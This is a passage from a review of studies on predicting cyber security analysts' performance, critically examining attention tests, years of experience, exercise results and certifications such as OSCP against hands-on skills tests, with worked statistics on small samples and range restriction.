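| Digits forwards | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Digits backwards | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Share of free choices on which people switched | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Extra time taken to switch on free choices | 0.12 | −0.67 |

Cole then combined orienting and switching time, both in milliseconds, in an equation fitted to the 15 people who had both scores:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.299 - 0.006 \times \text{orienting} - 0.00044 \times \text{switching time}$$

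Predicted accuracy is six percentage points lower, or between two and three alerts out of 40, when the orienting score is 10 milliseconds higher. The equation accounts for 60% of the variation in accuracy, or 54% after a standard adjustment for the number of predictors.

### Accuracy and missed attacks

Only two of the 40 alerts were real threats, because Cole dropped the last 50 of the simulator's original 90. Anyone who dismissed every alert would have scored 95%, which was the highest score in the group. One participant seems to have done that. Cole reports that someone correctly dismissed all 38 false alarms, and since nobody scored above 95%, that person must have missed both attacks. The reported totals and spread imply that three others missed one attack and twelve caught both.

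Accuracy in this task measures little except how rarely people raised false alarms. Its correlation with the false-alarm rate was −0.997. More accurate participants tended to catch fewer attacks (a correlation of −0.44), although that could be chance. Orienting and switching time may help to identify analysts who raise fewer false alarms and so waste less of their colleagues' time, but neither was clearly related to catching attacks.

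Two other scores were linked to how many attacks people caught. People caught fewer if they benefited more from a warning, which Cole suggests is a sign of poor vigilance, or if they slowed down more when they chose to switch. But both results depend on the few people, four at most, who missed any attacks.

Effort may explain some of the link between attention and accuracy. Participants used the investigation tools 145 times on average, but one used them only 20 times and so judged at least half the alerts without using any tools. People with lower orienting scores used the tools more (−0.69), and people who used the tools more were more accurate (0.54). Cole attributes this to quick orienting making it easier to gather evidence. But someone who rushed through the alerts for the $15 payment may also have been careless on the attention test, which used arrows, and Cole acknowledges that the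 task had no checks on engagement. When tool use is held constant, the correlation between orienting and accuracy falls from −0.65 to about −0.46.

### Why 60% is too high

The correlation of −0.65 has a 95% interval from about −0.87 to −0.23, so the true relationship could be very strong or fairly weak. Cole also chose the two predictors by how well they correlated with accuracy in the same people. Among nine scores, some will correlate with accuracy by chance, and choosing the highest correlations tends to select those scores. With 15 people, the best two of nine columns of random numbers would account for roughly a third of the variation in accuracy on average. Several of Cole's scores overlap, which would lower that figure, but Cole also tried error scores from the switching test, which would raise it. The adjustment from 60% to 54% doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects for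 the two predictors in the final equation but not for the ones Cole discarded.

A simple correction for testing nine predictors is to multiply each p-value by nine. This raises Cole's p-values from 0.006 to 0.054 for orienting and from 0.014 to 0.126 for switching time, so neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

Small samples also exaggerate the relationships that reach significance. With 16 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.50 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.30, Cole would have had only about a 20% chance of finding a significant result, and any such result would have overstated the relationship by at least two-thirds.

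Cole argues that precise measurement of each person makes up for the small sample, and that the results are "reliable enough to generalize to a much larger population". This claim is too strong, because precise measurement reduces the error in each person's score but can't make 16 people at one university representative of analysts elsewhere. The orienting score also isn't very precise. Its reliability was 0.61 when its developers tested people twice. At that level, an observed correlation of 0.65 implies a true correlation of about 0.84, which is hard to believe for a test that uses arrows. A fair check would be to use the unchanged equation to predict the accuracy of a new group of analysts. Cole does recommend a larger replication.

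Experience is another obvious predictor to test. Participants reported their years of work with intrusion detection systems and in cyber security generally, but Cole's table of correlations between 13 variables includes neither. It also omits age, although participants ranged from 18 to 64 and reactions slow with age. The results therefore don't show whether attention predicts accuracy better than experience does, or improves predictions based on experience.

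### Supervisors' ratings of 139 workers

Correlations are much lower in a larger study of people doing their normal jobs. *From C++ to Conscientiousness* (Dreibelbis, 2019) compared answers from 139 cyber security workers in two industries with ratings from their supervisors. Lif and colleagues summarise the correlations from this study. The intervals here are calculated for a group of that size.

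| Predictor | Correlation with ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learning orientation | 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.46 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.44 |
| Problem-solving | 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.44 |
| Error detection | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.38 |
| Emotional stability | 0.17 | 0.00 to 0.33 |

Learning orientation is the wish to master new skills. Seven other measures, including extraversion and technical knowledge, had no significant relationship with the ratings. Five significant results out of twelve is far more than chance would usually produce, so these findings are more reliable than Cole's. The relationships are modest, though. The strongest predictor accounts for about 10% of the variation in the ratings, and the intervals overlap too much to say which predictor is best.

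Dreibelbis concludes that ability, personality and motivation improve performance by making people better at solving problems. The data fit this account, but the participants already had their jobs, so doing well at work could also have made them more eager to learn. Supervisors seldom know about missed intrusions, so conscientiousness may predict their ratings better than it predicts detection.

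Knowledge was a much better predictor in research for the US Army. *Predictors of Cyber Performance* (Uhl, Burbelo and colleagues, 2020) compared knowledge, interests, cognitive aptitude and personality as predictors of supervisors' ratings in military cyber operations. The strongest predictors were knowledge of the field and level of interest in physical activities. Knowledge may have done worse in Dreibelbis's study because the workers held a variety of jobs, and a single measure of technical knowledge may not suit all of them. It is hard to see how an interest in physical activities would affect anyone's ability to spot an intrusion, so Army supervisors may partly have been rating how well people fitted into military life.

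### Self-regulation in a Norwegian exercise

Conscientious people tend to be good at controlling their own behaviour. In *Self-Regulation and Cognitive Agility in Cyber Operations*, Jøsok, Lugo and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect of this ability in a live exercise. Final-year cadets at the Norwegian Defence Cyber Academy filled in a 63-item questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control one's own thoughts, emotions and actions, and then spent four days defending networks against three professional attackers.

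The outcome in Jøsok and colleagues' study was how much cadets' mental focus moved, not how well they defended. Every hour from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., cadets marked their current focus on a map. One axis ran from the cyber world to the physical world, and the other from tactical details to strategy. A cadet taking malware apart would mark the lower left, and one considering what the malware meant for the whole operation would mark a higher point. Both axes ran from −100 to 100, so a move from (−50, −50) to (50, 50) covers a distance of about 141. The researchers added up these distances and called the total a measure of "cognitive agility".

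Self-regulation scores correlated at 0.69 with total distance and accounted for 43% of its variation after adjustment. Jøsok and colleagues report a sample of 23, but their regression results imply that only 16 cadets had complete data. With 16 cadets, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.29 to 0.88.

A long distance could come from a cadet who connects technical clues with the wider situation or from one who can't concentrate, so it isn't necessarily a sign of good defence. It could also depend on the job, since each team organised itself, and a cadet who briefed the commander would have to think about strategy more often than one who read logs all day. The number of marks also affects the distance, because leaving one out never lengthens the total path and usually shortens it. If some cadets forgot to report, the others would have looked more agile simply because they followed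 instructions.

The questionnaire also gave conflicting results. Cadets with higher total scores tended to move more, but those who scored higher on triggering change, one of its seven parts, tended to move less (a correlation of −0.66). Jøsok and colleagues suggest that a cadet who notices something important stops to examine it. That explanation is reasonable, but if moving and staying put can both be signs of good self-regulation, distance moved is a poor measure of performance.

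Jøsok and colleagues cite earlier work that links this kind of agility to performance in cyber operations, and conclude that self-regulation is also associated with performance. But self-regulation and performance could each correlate with agility without correlating with each other, and the study did not record whether the cadets detected or stopped attacks. Cole objects that the cadets' outcome measure is too similar to the predictor, and recommends testing attention and performance directly instead.

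### Attention control in the US Navy

Direct tests of attention have a technical problem of their own when they subtract one reaction time from another. If two reaction times each have a reliability of r and correlate with each other at c, and they are equally spread out, the reliability of the difference is

$$\frac{r-c}{1-c}$$

If the scores in both conditions have a reliability of r = 0.95 and correlate at c = 0.90, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.50. Quick people are quick in both conditions, so subtraction removes most of the real differences between people and leaves much of the noise.

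Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, in *Attention Control Measures Improve the Prediction of Performance in Navy Trainees*, avoided this by scoring how many answers people got right. In one of their tests, an asterisk flickers on one side of the screen, and the participant must look the other way to catch a letter that appears for a tenth of a second. Another briefly shows red and blue rectangles, and the participant must remember the angles of the rectangles in one colour and ignore the rest. In the third, the participant watches a circle for up to 12 seconds, waiting for a letter to flash inside it. Reliabilities were between 0.83 and 0.87 among trainee air traffic controllers, but lower among pilots.

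The 490 participants were Navy and Marine trainees in aviation and air traffic control, none of them in cyber security. Air traffic control is somewhat like monitoring a network, because controllers have to follow several streams of information at once. Only 36% of the 119 air traffic control trainees in the study finished their course without repeating any of it.

Attention control uniquely accounted for 9.1% of the variation in these setbacks, and the AFQT for 5.2%. This comparison favours the attention tests because the Navy had already selected the trainees partly on the AFQT. After Burgoyne and colleagues corrected for range restriction, the AFQT alone accounted for 31% of the variation, attention control alone for 23%, and both together for 38%. With this correction, the AFQT's unique contribution was 15 percentage points and attention control's was 7.

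Even before correction, the improvement over the AFQT was not statistically significant. Only 56 trainees had all the necessary scores. Among them, adding the three attention tests to the AFQT increased the variance explained by 7.3 percentage points, but adding three columns of random numbers would have increased it by about 5. The tests did make a statistically significant improvement in predicting who would fail the course, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 77% to 82%, or three more trainees out of 56.

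Among the 78 flight officers, who navigate rather than fly, attention tests seemed to help predict classroom results, but the improvement was again not statistically significant. Among the 293 student pilots, the tests added almost nothing. That sample gave a 94% chance of detecting a gain of five percentage points, so the tests probably don't help much with pilots, whose work also demands concentration.

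Researchers therefore need to test separately whether attention scores help select network defenders, using more than two real attacks per person. With about 85 analysts, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 between attention scores and hit rates. The analysis should also include each analyst's age and years of experience.

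## Years of experience in live defence exercises

Few researchers have compared defenders' experience with how well they do in an exercise. The most detailed comparisons come from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and a group led by the US Army Research Laboratory, which studied a student competition.

### Sandia's incident response exercises

Sandia runs a training event called Tracer FIRE, short for Forensic and Incident Response Exercise. After lectures on software tools and attackers' methods, teams of up to six people investigate an attack on a fictional organisation. They earn points by solving puzzles, such as finding which archive file on a flash drive has altered dates. Each solution gives a clue about who the attackers are and what they want. Nobody attacks the teams during the event, so it tests investigation rather than live detection.

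McClain, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Human Performance within Computer Security Incident Response Teams*, studied 26 people at two of these events in 2014. Participants rated their experience with six topics and eight tools on a scale from 0 (none) through 2 (three months or less) to 6 (more than three years). Most were close to beginners, with an average total of about 18 out of 84. Eleven of the 14 items averaged 1.5 or less. The main exceptions were network analysis and Wireshark, a program for examining captured network traffic, which both averaged just over 3.

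The researchers summarised each person's experience as the total of all 14 ratings and as the highest rating. Someone who has spent four years on network analysis with Wireshark and nothing else has a total of 12 and a highest rating of 6, while someone who has spent a couple of months on everything has a total of 28 and a highest rating of 2.

| Outcome | Correlation with total | Correlation with highest rating |
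|---|---|---|
| Points earned | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| Submitted any answers | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Earlier first answer | −0.02 | 0.54 |
| Quicker correct answers | 0.04 | 0.55 |

Total experience was unrelated to results (correlation −0.01), but people with long experience in at least one area tended to do better (correlation 0.50). The 95% interval for the second correlation is 0.14 to 0.74, so the relationship could be weak or strong. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value below 0.001, but it assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, and more than half of the participants scored zero.

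Only 12 of the 26 participants submitted any answers. The significance levels that McClain and colleagues report for speed fit a sample of 26 but not one of 12, so those results seem to include people who never answered. If so, the last two rows of the table may largely repeat the second row. Teammates also worked on puzzles together, and only the person who submitted the answer got the credit. If teams let their most experienced member submit the answers, the same correlations would appear even if everyone had contributed equally.

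The figures also imply that, among people with the same highest rating, those with a higher total earned fewer points (a correlation of about −0.52). Since broad experience is unlikely to make anyone a worse investigator, people who knew a little about everything may have spent their time helping teammates, who then got the points.

Many participants' highest rating was probably for network analysis or Wireshark. McClain and colleagues also searched all 14 items for the combination that best predicted points. Experience with Wireshark was by far the strongest predictor, and three items together accounted for 73% of the variation. The search for good predictors inflates that figure, as it did Cole's 60%. On average, 14 columns of random numbers used together would account for 56% of the variation among 26 people. But the result for Wireshark is strong enough that luck alone probably doesn't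 explain it.

However, in the same equation, people with more experience of reverse-engineering compiled programs earned fewer points. This could be chance, or these specialists may have taken on the hardest puzzles. The organisers had only estimated each puzzle's difficulty, so the points may not have made up for the extra work.

### How experienced people used their tools

Software on each laptop logged windows, keystrokes and mouse clicks. Neither measure of experience was significantly related to how long people worked on one goal at a time, how many actions they took or how often they switched between tools.

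Participants with more experience made greater use of some everyday software. Experience correlated at 0.77 with use of Windows Task Manager, which lists running programs, at 0.67 with VMware, which runs simulated computers, and at 0.48 with the Windows command line. Autopsy, which examines disks, was the only specialist security tool whose use correlated significantly with experience. Participants used 62 programs in all, so a few of these correlations could be due to chance, but those for Task Manager and VMware are probably too strong for that.

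*Factors Impacting Performance in Competitive Cyber Exercises* (Silva, McClain and colleagues, 2014), an earlier Sandia study, followed 11 professionals through Tracer FIRE. Those who used general-purpose tools more, such as Excel for sorting and filtering data, submitted more correct answers (a correlation of 0.81) and earned more points (0.74). This may be because a spreadsheet helps investigators see how the evidence fits together after specialist software has extracted it.

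Most of these measures are totals, though, and nearly all totals are higher for people who work harder. The professionals submitted an average of 29 answers each (standard deviation 20) and got only a quarter of them right. Switching between tools correlated at 0.88 with the number of wrong answers. Silva and colleagues see frequent switching as a sign of being lost, but someone who attempts more puzzles will also switch tools more often and make more mistakes. The share of answers that were correct is a better measure, and it correlated at 0.64 with the average time spent per answer. Participants in this study also rated their own experience, but the paper doesn't compare these ratings with results.

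Experts' habits are also a poor guide to success. *Automated Performance Assessment in Cyber Training Exercises* (Abbott, McClain and colleagues, 2015) divided the logs of the same 26 people into 379 blocks of work. People were less likely to submit an answer in blocks where they used Task Manager more, and more likely to submit a wrong answer in blocks where they used the Windows file explorer more. Experienced people favoured both programs and the command line, but of the three, only the command line was associated with fewer wrong answers. All these relationships were weak. Abbott and colleagues say the earlier report showed that people with more experience performed better, but this holds only for the highest rating.

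Sandia also tracked the eye movements of student interns as they searched screenshots from security tools. *Measuring Expert and Novice Performance within Computer Security Incident Response Teams*, by Silva, Emmanuel and colleagues, reports that the students took about three times as long as the expert reference to find the relevant part of the screen. The reference was the path that one specialist expected an expert's gaze to follow. No expert took the test, so the result doesn't show how much faster experts are.

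### Eight student teams under attack

*Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (Buchler et al., 2018) studied the 2017 Mid-Atlantic Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Eight teams of eight students spent two days defending a fictional software company's network against live attackers, who tried to steal data, deface websites and take over servers.

Teams earned points for keeping ten services running and for completing office tasks such as writing policies. They lost points when attackers achieved their goals. They could also write reports on the attacks they detected, giving the addresses involved, a timeline, the damage and a plan for repairs. A thorough report could reduce the penalty for the attack, but an incomplete one earned nothing.

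The students reported how many years they had been competing and which skills or roles they brought to the team. Observers rated each team's collaboration. Buchler and colleagues then used Bayesian regression, which gives a range of probable values for each effect. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, so a value of 0.67 means that a team whose average experience is one standard deviation higher should score 0.67 standard deviations higher. The last column shows the effects with the number of roles and the quality of collaboration held constant.

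| Score | Years alone (95% interval) | Years with roles and collaboration held constant (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping services running | 0.67 (−0.36 to 1.69) | −0.22 (−1.04 to 0.61) |
| Office tasks | 0.66 (−0.39 to 1.67) | −0.11 (−1.33 to 1.56) |
| Resisting attackers | −0.12 (−1.47 to 1.27) | 0.46 (−1.75 to 2.75) |
| Incident reports | 0.56 (−0.60 to 1.71) | 1.22 (−0.45 to 2.91) |

Every interval includes zero. Buchler and colleagues treat a predictor as informative if less than 10% of its probable values lie on the wrong side of zero, but about one in five useless predictors would pass that test as either a positive or a negative predictor.

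More experienced teams seemed to do better at running services and completing office tasks, but they also covered more roles (years of experience and number of roles had a correlation of 0.79). The number of roles predicted the services score better than years did, and the effect of years disappeared once the researchers accounted for roles. In their discussion, Buchler and colleagues still call years a "uniquely positive predictor" of the services score, which contradicts their own estimate of −0.22.

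For incident reports, the effect of years instead rose from 0.56 by itself to 1.22 in the combined model, while the effect of the number of roles went from almost nothing (0.06) to strongly negative (−0.95). Buchler and colleagues conclude that good reports require long experience and a narrow focus. They may be right, but when two predictors are so closely related, the combined model depends heavily on the few teams whose experience and number of roles don't match. With eight teams, one unusual team could produce this result. The finding deserves another test because writing a good report involves both detecting an intrusion and reconstructing it.

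Years of experience had no clear relationship with the score for resisting attackers, which is the score closest to the purpose of defence. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction, so this result doesn't show that experience is useless. With eight teams, a correlation must be at least 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Researchers would need about 29 teams for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.50.

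Even a clear result would have applied to teams, not individuals. A university that sends the same students back each year may also have better coaches and more practice sessions. The survey suggests that teams with similar years of experience can differ a lot in skill. Buchler and colleagues sorted teams by their mix of skills into novice, proficient and expert groups. Half the members of the proficient teams described themselves as still in training, compared with few or none in the expert teams, yet the two groups averaged 3.2 and 3.4 years of experience. The researchers' study of the previous year's competition didn't include years of experience, so it can't confirm any of these results.

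### Newer exercise studies

Researchers now have much better records of what people do in exercises, but they still rarely compare those records with years of experience. *Sabermetrics for Cyber* (Rivera, Booz and Hammerstein, 2025) describes a system that saves commands and software use from the President's Cup, a competition for US government employees. The paper compares two people who attempted the same forensic puzzle. One solved it in 36 minutes, including 19 in the forensics tool Autopsy, while the other spent 56 minutes in Autopsy and failed. The paper concludes that the first person had greater mastery of the tool, which is reasonable, though a single puzzle is weak evidence. It doesn't report how many years of experience either person had.

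*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský et al., 2026) studied 76 students in 23 teams in the Czech Republic and Estonia. The teams worked through simulated incidents in a web browser, using simplified tools and answering emails from fictional colleagues. A statistical model used the emails and activity logs to predict which tasks teams would complete. Given one completed and one uncompleted task, it ranked the completed one higher about 80% of the time.

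This model can't help anyone choose defenders beforehand, because it uses what teams do during the exercise. Experience wasn't among its predictors. The organisers had also balanced the Czech teams by skill, which would have hidden much of the effect of experience. In one of the analyses, about a fifth of the variation in success came from lasting differences between teams, which experience might partly explain. The Estonian session included university teams, vocational-school teams and a team of educators, and comparing their results would have been a first step towards testing this.

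### Experience before a new job

Far more research has been done on other occupations, and it suggests that experience is a weak predictor of performance. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples of workers. It found that experience gained before joining an organisation correlated at 0.06 with job performance, 0.11 with performance in training and 0.00 with whether people left. With a correlation of 0.06, a candidate in the more experienced half has about a 52% chance of being in the better-performing half. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett and colleagues) gives a figure of 0.07 for years of experience, but this probably comes from the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

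In an article for LSE's business blog, Van Iddekinge and colleagues cite an analysis in which over 80% of online job advertisements required or preferred experience. They also note that most earlier research measured time in the current job, which correlated moderately with performance. For example, Quiñones and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.27 in a 1995 review of 44 samples.

Both results could be correct. A network analyst who stays in one job learns what is normal on that network, and loses much of the benefit of that knowledge by moving. Experience before a new job is therefore the better comparison for defenders recruited to protect a network they have never seen. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that prior experience predicts performance somewhat better when people have only just started, as everyone in an exercise has, but this finding comes from a small part of their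 data.

### What a year of experience leaves out

Two analysts with the same years of experience can have had very different amounts of useful practice. One who investigates an intrusion every month and finds out each time whether the diagnosis was right gets far more than one who spends the year dismissing false alarms. Van Iddekinge and colleagues make a similar point about jobs in general, that having held a job doesn't show how well somebody did it. The content of training matters too. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier Tracer FIRE study in which teams that had learned about attackers' tactics did better than teams that had learned to use the software.

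Security staff with the same job title can also do different work. According to McClain and colleagues, those in many organisations mainly check that software is up to date and rarely have the expertise to handle a serious incident. Others sort alerts and pass the difficult cases on, and only some carry out full investigations. Someone's years of experience in cyber security therefore do not show which of these tasks they have done.

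Each extra year of experience may also help less than the one before. Suppose an analyst starts with a hit rate of 40%, can eventually reach 80%, and closes half the remaining gap each year. The hit rate is 60% after one year, 70% after two and almost 79% after five, then rises by only about one percentage point over the next ten years. Years of experience would then predict performance well among beginners but hardly at all among people with five to fifteen years. Sandia's scale partly accounts for this by separating one month of experience from three months but grouping together everyone with more than three years.

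Finally, people who stay in a job differ from those who leave. If weak analysts quit, the veterans will be better than the newcomers even if nobody improves with practice. If managers promote the best analysts out of monitoring, the veterans who remain may look no better than newcomers, even though practice helped them. A comparison of defenders at one point in time can't separate these effects from learning.

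### The case for task-specific experience

Total years of experience may predict little because they mix relevant and irrelevant experience. Practice may still help, and someone who has recently done the same task many times may have a large advantage.

Even broadly relevant experience seems to predict performance poorly. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues looked only at experience with tasks, jobs or occupations related to the new position, the correlation with performance was still just 0.07. An employer who requires "five years in cyber security" instead of "five years of work" may therefore gain very little.

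The evidence is better for experience with particular tasks. In Van Iddekinge and colleagues' data, such experience predicted performance in training, although this result again came from few samples. In Quiñones and colleagues' review, experience with tasks correlated at 0.41 with job performance, and measures of amount, such as how many times a person had done something, correlated at 0.43. Experience in general correlated more strongly with objective measures such as work samples (0.39) than with ratings (0.24), so studies that rely on supervisors' ratings may underestimate the value of experience.

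Of the results here, only Sandia's compare broad and specific experience in the same defenders, and they favour specific experience. In the student competition, however, years of competing had no clear relationship with resisting attackers, although this is a fairly specific measure compared with years of study or work. Self-rated experts at Lithuania's Amber Mist exercise found more of the evidence than novices did, but the ratings covered general proficiency rather than practice at particular tasks.

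None of these studies tested whether recent experience matters more than older experience. Sandia's questionnaire asked how long people had used a tool but not when they last used it. Someone who used Wireshark daily for four years and then spent a decade in management would get the top rating, while someone who had used it daily for the past six months would get a 3.

Organisers could easily ask better questions, such as how many intrusions a person has investigated in the past year, what kinds they were, and how often the person found out what had happened. The exercise system that Rivera and colleagues describe has more than 5,000 users and already records how they work. If even a few hundred of them answered these questions and gave their total years of experience, researchers could see which answers best predict who solves the exercises.

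## Certifications compared with a hands-on skills test

A recruiter who can't judge a candidate's experience can ask for a certificate, which is easy to check. *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025) found that employers asked for a professional certification in 50.2% of the job advertisements analyzed. How much a certificate reveals about a defender depends partly on what the exam involved.

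### What the exams test

*Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes the main certification exams of the time. CISSP, the certificate that job advertisements mention most, mainly tested factual knowledge, as did Security+ and Certified Ethical Hacker. GIAC, whose certificates go with SANS training courses, used multiple-choice questions and required a research paper for its gold level. CASP+ combined multiple-choice questions with practical tasks. The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) exam was a 24-hour practical test of penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

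A multiple-choice exam can cover many topics quickly, but it lists the right answer among the options. For example, a candidate might have to pick which of four log entries suggests a stolen password. At work, an analyst has to find that entry among thousands without knowing it is there. Guessing also raises scores, so someone who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 70%.

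In a practical exam, candidates have to decide what to look for, get their tools to work and recover from their own mistakes. But even a long practical exam covers only a few situations, so the result depends more on which ones come up.

### Money, employers and motivation

Whether people have certificates depends partly on skill and partly on who pays, so of two equally good analysts, only the one whose employer covers the cost may have one. *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* puts the cost of CISSP at about $749. In the U.S. Army's *Cyber Shield 2016 expands training opportunities* (2016), a National Guard defender who took a SANS course during Cyber Shield, a military exercise, describes such classes as expensive and adds that "it's hard to get the state to pay for it". The 2022 exercise offered 15 classes and certifications free of charge, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Navy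 Participates in National Guard’s Cyber Shield 2022* (2022). The SANS Institute advertises a programme with four GIAC certifications as eligible for most employers' tuition assistance.

Some employers also make certificates compulsory. US Defense Department rules, for example, list the ones that qualify people for incident response work. A certificate is a poor sign of unusual skill or interest among staff who all need one to keep their jobs.

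Motivation is harder to dismiss, because it may itself improve performance. Somebody who spends months of evenings preparing for a difficult exam probably cares about the subject. Whether a certificate predicts performance through skill or through motivation hardly matters to a recruiter who only wants a prediction. But a candidate without a certificate may lack skill, interest or money, and the recruiter can't tell which.

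A certificate also doesn't show differences in skill among the people who hold it. Even if having one perfectly separated the more skilled half of a group from the less skilled half, it would correlate with skill at only about 0.80, because everyone within each half would count the same.

### The GAMBiT experiment

*Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) compares the OSCP certification with a purpose-built skills test called Cedar Bunny as predictors of how far people would get in a two-day hacking experiment. The experiment was part of GAMBiT, a project on turning attackers' cognitive biases against them. GAMBiT needed participants who could find their way around a realistic network. Cedar Bunny is a capture-the-flag test, a format in which participants typically break into systems to find hidden pieces of text.

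*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the main experiment, in which participants attacked a simulated small business and tried to steal valuable data. The network had 38 virtual machines, 13 of which formed the only workable route to the best-protected targets. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) reports that each person started from an identical machine and had two eight-hour days. Participants received new objectives every four hours, such as mapping the developers' network or stealing finance records.

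OSCP holders scored significantly higher than other participants on Cedar Bunny (p < 0.001) and got further in the experiment (p = 0.002). With 61 people, a p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, so holding the certificate would account for roughly 15% of the variation in progress.

### Rank correlation

Cedar Bunny scores had a rank correlation of 0.344 with progress. A rank correlation, written ρ, compares the order in which people finished on two measures and ignores the gaps between them. If there are no ties, the formula is

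$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of people and d is the difference between a person's two ranks. Suppose the people who came first, second, third, fourth and fifth on the test came fourth, first, second, third and fifth in the experiment. The differences are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 12. This gives ρ = 1 − 72/120, or 0.4, slightly higher than the GAMBiT result.

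Ranks suit this experiment because the steps along an attack route are not equally hard. Getting from the second machine to the third might take ten minutes, and from the third to the fourth a day. Ranks also prevent one exceptional attacker from dominating the result.

If scores and progress both follow bell curves, a ρ of 0.344 means the higher scorer in a random pair would get further about 62% of the time. With 61 people, the 95% interval for ρ is roughly 0.10 to 0.55, so the test could be anything from a weak predictor to a very good one.

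Some of the differences in progress came from psychological traps, such as fake administrator accounts, rather than from skill. Beltz and colleagues found that the 41 of 61 participants who attacked networks containing these traps got less far than the 20 who faced none (p = 0.0495). An analysis that doesn't account for the traps will tend to underestimate how useful both the certificate and the test are.

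### What the test added to the certificate

The GAMBiT researchers used hierarchical regression, which adds predictors in a chosen order, to measure the test's incremental validity, or how much it improves prediction beyond the certificate. They first predicted progress from the certificate alone, then added test scores. Adding the scores raised the explained share of variation in progress by 5.2 percentage points.

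The order matters because the two predictors overlap. The square of 0.344 is 0.118, so the test alone accounts for about 12% of the variation in ranks. But certificate holders tended to do well on the test, and in the regression the overlap is counted toward whichever predictor is entered first. If the certificate accounts for about 15% when entered first, adding the test brings the total to about 20%. If the test were entered first, it would account for about 12%, and the certificate would add about eight points. These figures are rough because they combine a rank correlation with ordinary regression, but they suggest that a yes-or-no question about OSCP predicted progress about as well as the specially built test.

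Adding the test raises validity from about 0.39 to 0.45, similar to the uncorrected gain of 0.051 when the US Cyber Test was added to the AFQT. Some of the gain could be luck, because a column of random numbers would add about 1.4 percentage points of explained variance on average in a group of this size. By the same rough calculation, the p-value for the test's contribution is about 0.06. The study is therefore reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the test adds value.

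### How screening narrowed the range

The correlations come from people who had passed the screening. Beltz and colleagues report how many people remained at each stage of recruitment, across all rounds of the experiment.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Completed the screening questionnaire | 269 |
| Passed the questionnaire | 203 |
| Completed the skills test | 148 |
| Passed the skills test | 100 |
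| Had a place in the schedule | 89 |
| Finished the experiment | 61 |

About a third of those who took the skills test failed it, so the experiment has no data on how they would have performed. If scores followed a bell curve, removing the lowest third would reduce their standard deviation to about 69% of its original size. The usual correction for range restriction then raises the correlation from 0.344 to about 0.47 among everyone who took the test, with an interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.69. These figures are approximate because the correction is designed for ordinary correlations.

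Screening probably weakened the result for the certificate too. Certificate holders scored higher, so most of the people who failed were presumably non-holders. The non-holders who remained were therefore better than the average non-holder applicant, which would have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

Failure explains only part of the drop from 269 people to 61. Of the 208 who left, 66 failed the questionnaire and 48 failed the skills test. The other 94 had passed everything they completed but dropped out, perhaps because they lost interest or couldn't spare two days. The final group was therefore also selected for free time and persistence, and anyone who recruits with a long skills test will have the same problem.

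### From attackers to defenders

All 61 participants were attackers, so these results apply to network defenders only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for the general method of testing people on a sample of the task. OSCP candidates spend a day breaking into systems, and GAMBiT participants spent two days doing much the same thing, which may be why the certificate worked so well. By that reasoning, a good certificate for defenders would require candidates to find and investigate an intrusion.

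OSCP itself may not predict defensive skill. Attackers usually know when they have succeeded, because a password works or a machine lets them in, whereas defenders often have to decide whether a slightly odd event matters and may never find out if they were right. CISA's list of tasks for incident responders also includes copying disks in a way that preserves evidence, which an attacker has no reason to practise. Knowing how attacks work should help a defender recognise one, but the GAMBiT study didn't test this.

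### The case for screening with a hands-on test

The simplest way to screen people is to ask them about their skills, but some will lie to get into a paid study. *Lie for a Dime* reports four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where many participants misrepresented themselves to meet the entry requirements. The problem is worst when few people qualify. If 20 people in 1,000 have the right skills and 5% of the other 980 claim to have them, 49 of the 69 people who appear to qualify will be lying.

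Quiz results are harder to fake. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021), another experiment with attackers, required candidates to answer seven out of ten questions correctly on topics such as network scanning, and 71 of 95 passed. However, candidates took the quiz online, where they could presumably look up the answers, and it tested their knowledge of attacks rather than their ability to carry one out.

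Hands-on tests avoid most of these problems and have predicted performance in many other jobs, but someone has to build the network, keep it running and mark the results. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* therefore proposes mixed screening, which accepts certificates as an efficient substitute for testing and uses a skills test to find capable people without certificates.

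Suppose 100 of 200 applicants are capable. Fifty applicants have the certificate, including 40 of the capable ones. If a recruiter accepts only certificate holders, 80% of the group is capable, but 60 capable people are missed. Now suppose the other 150 take a skills test that passes 80% of the capable applicants and 20% of the rest. Accepting those who pass adds 48 capable people and 18 others. The group more than doubles, from 50 to 116, while the capable share falls only from 80% to 76%.

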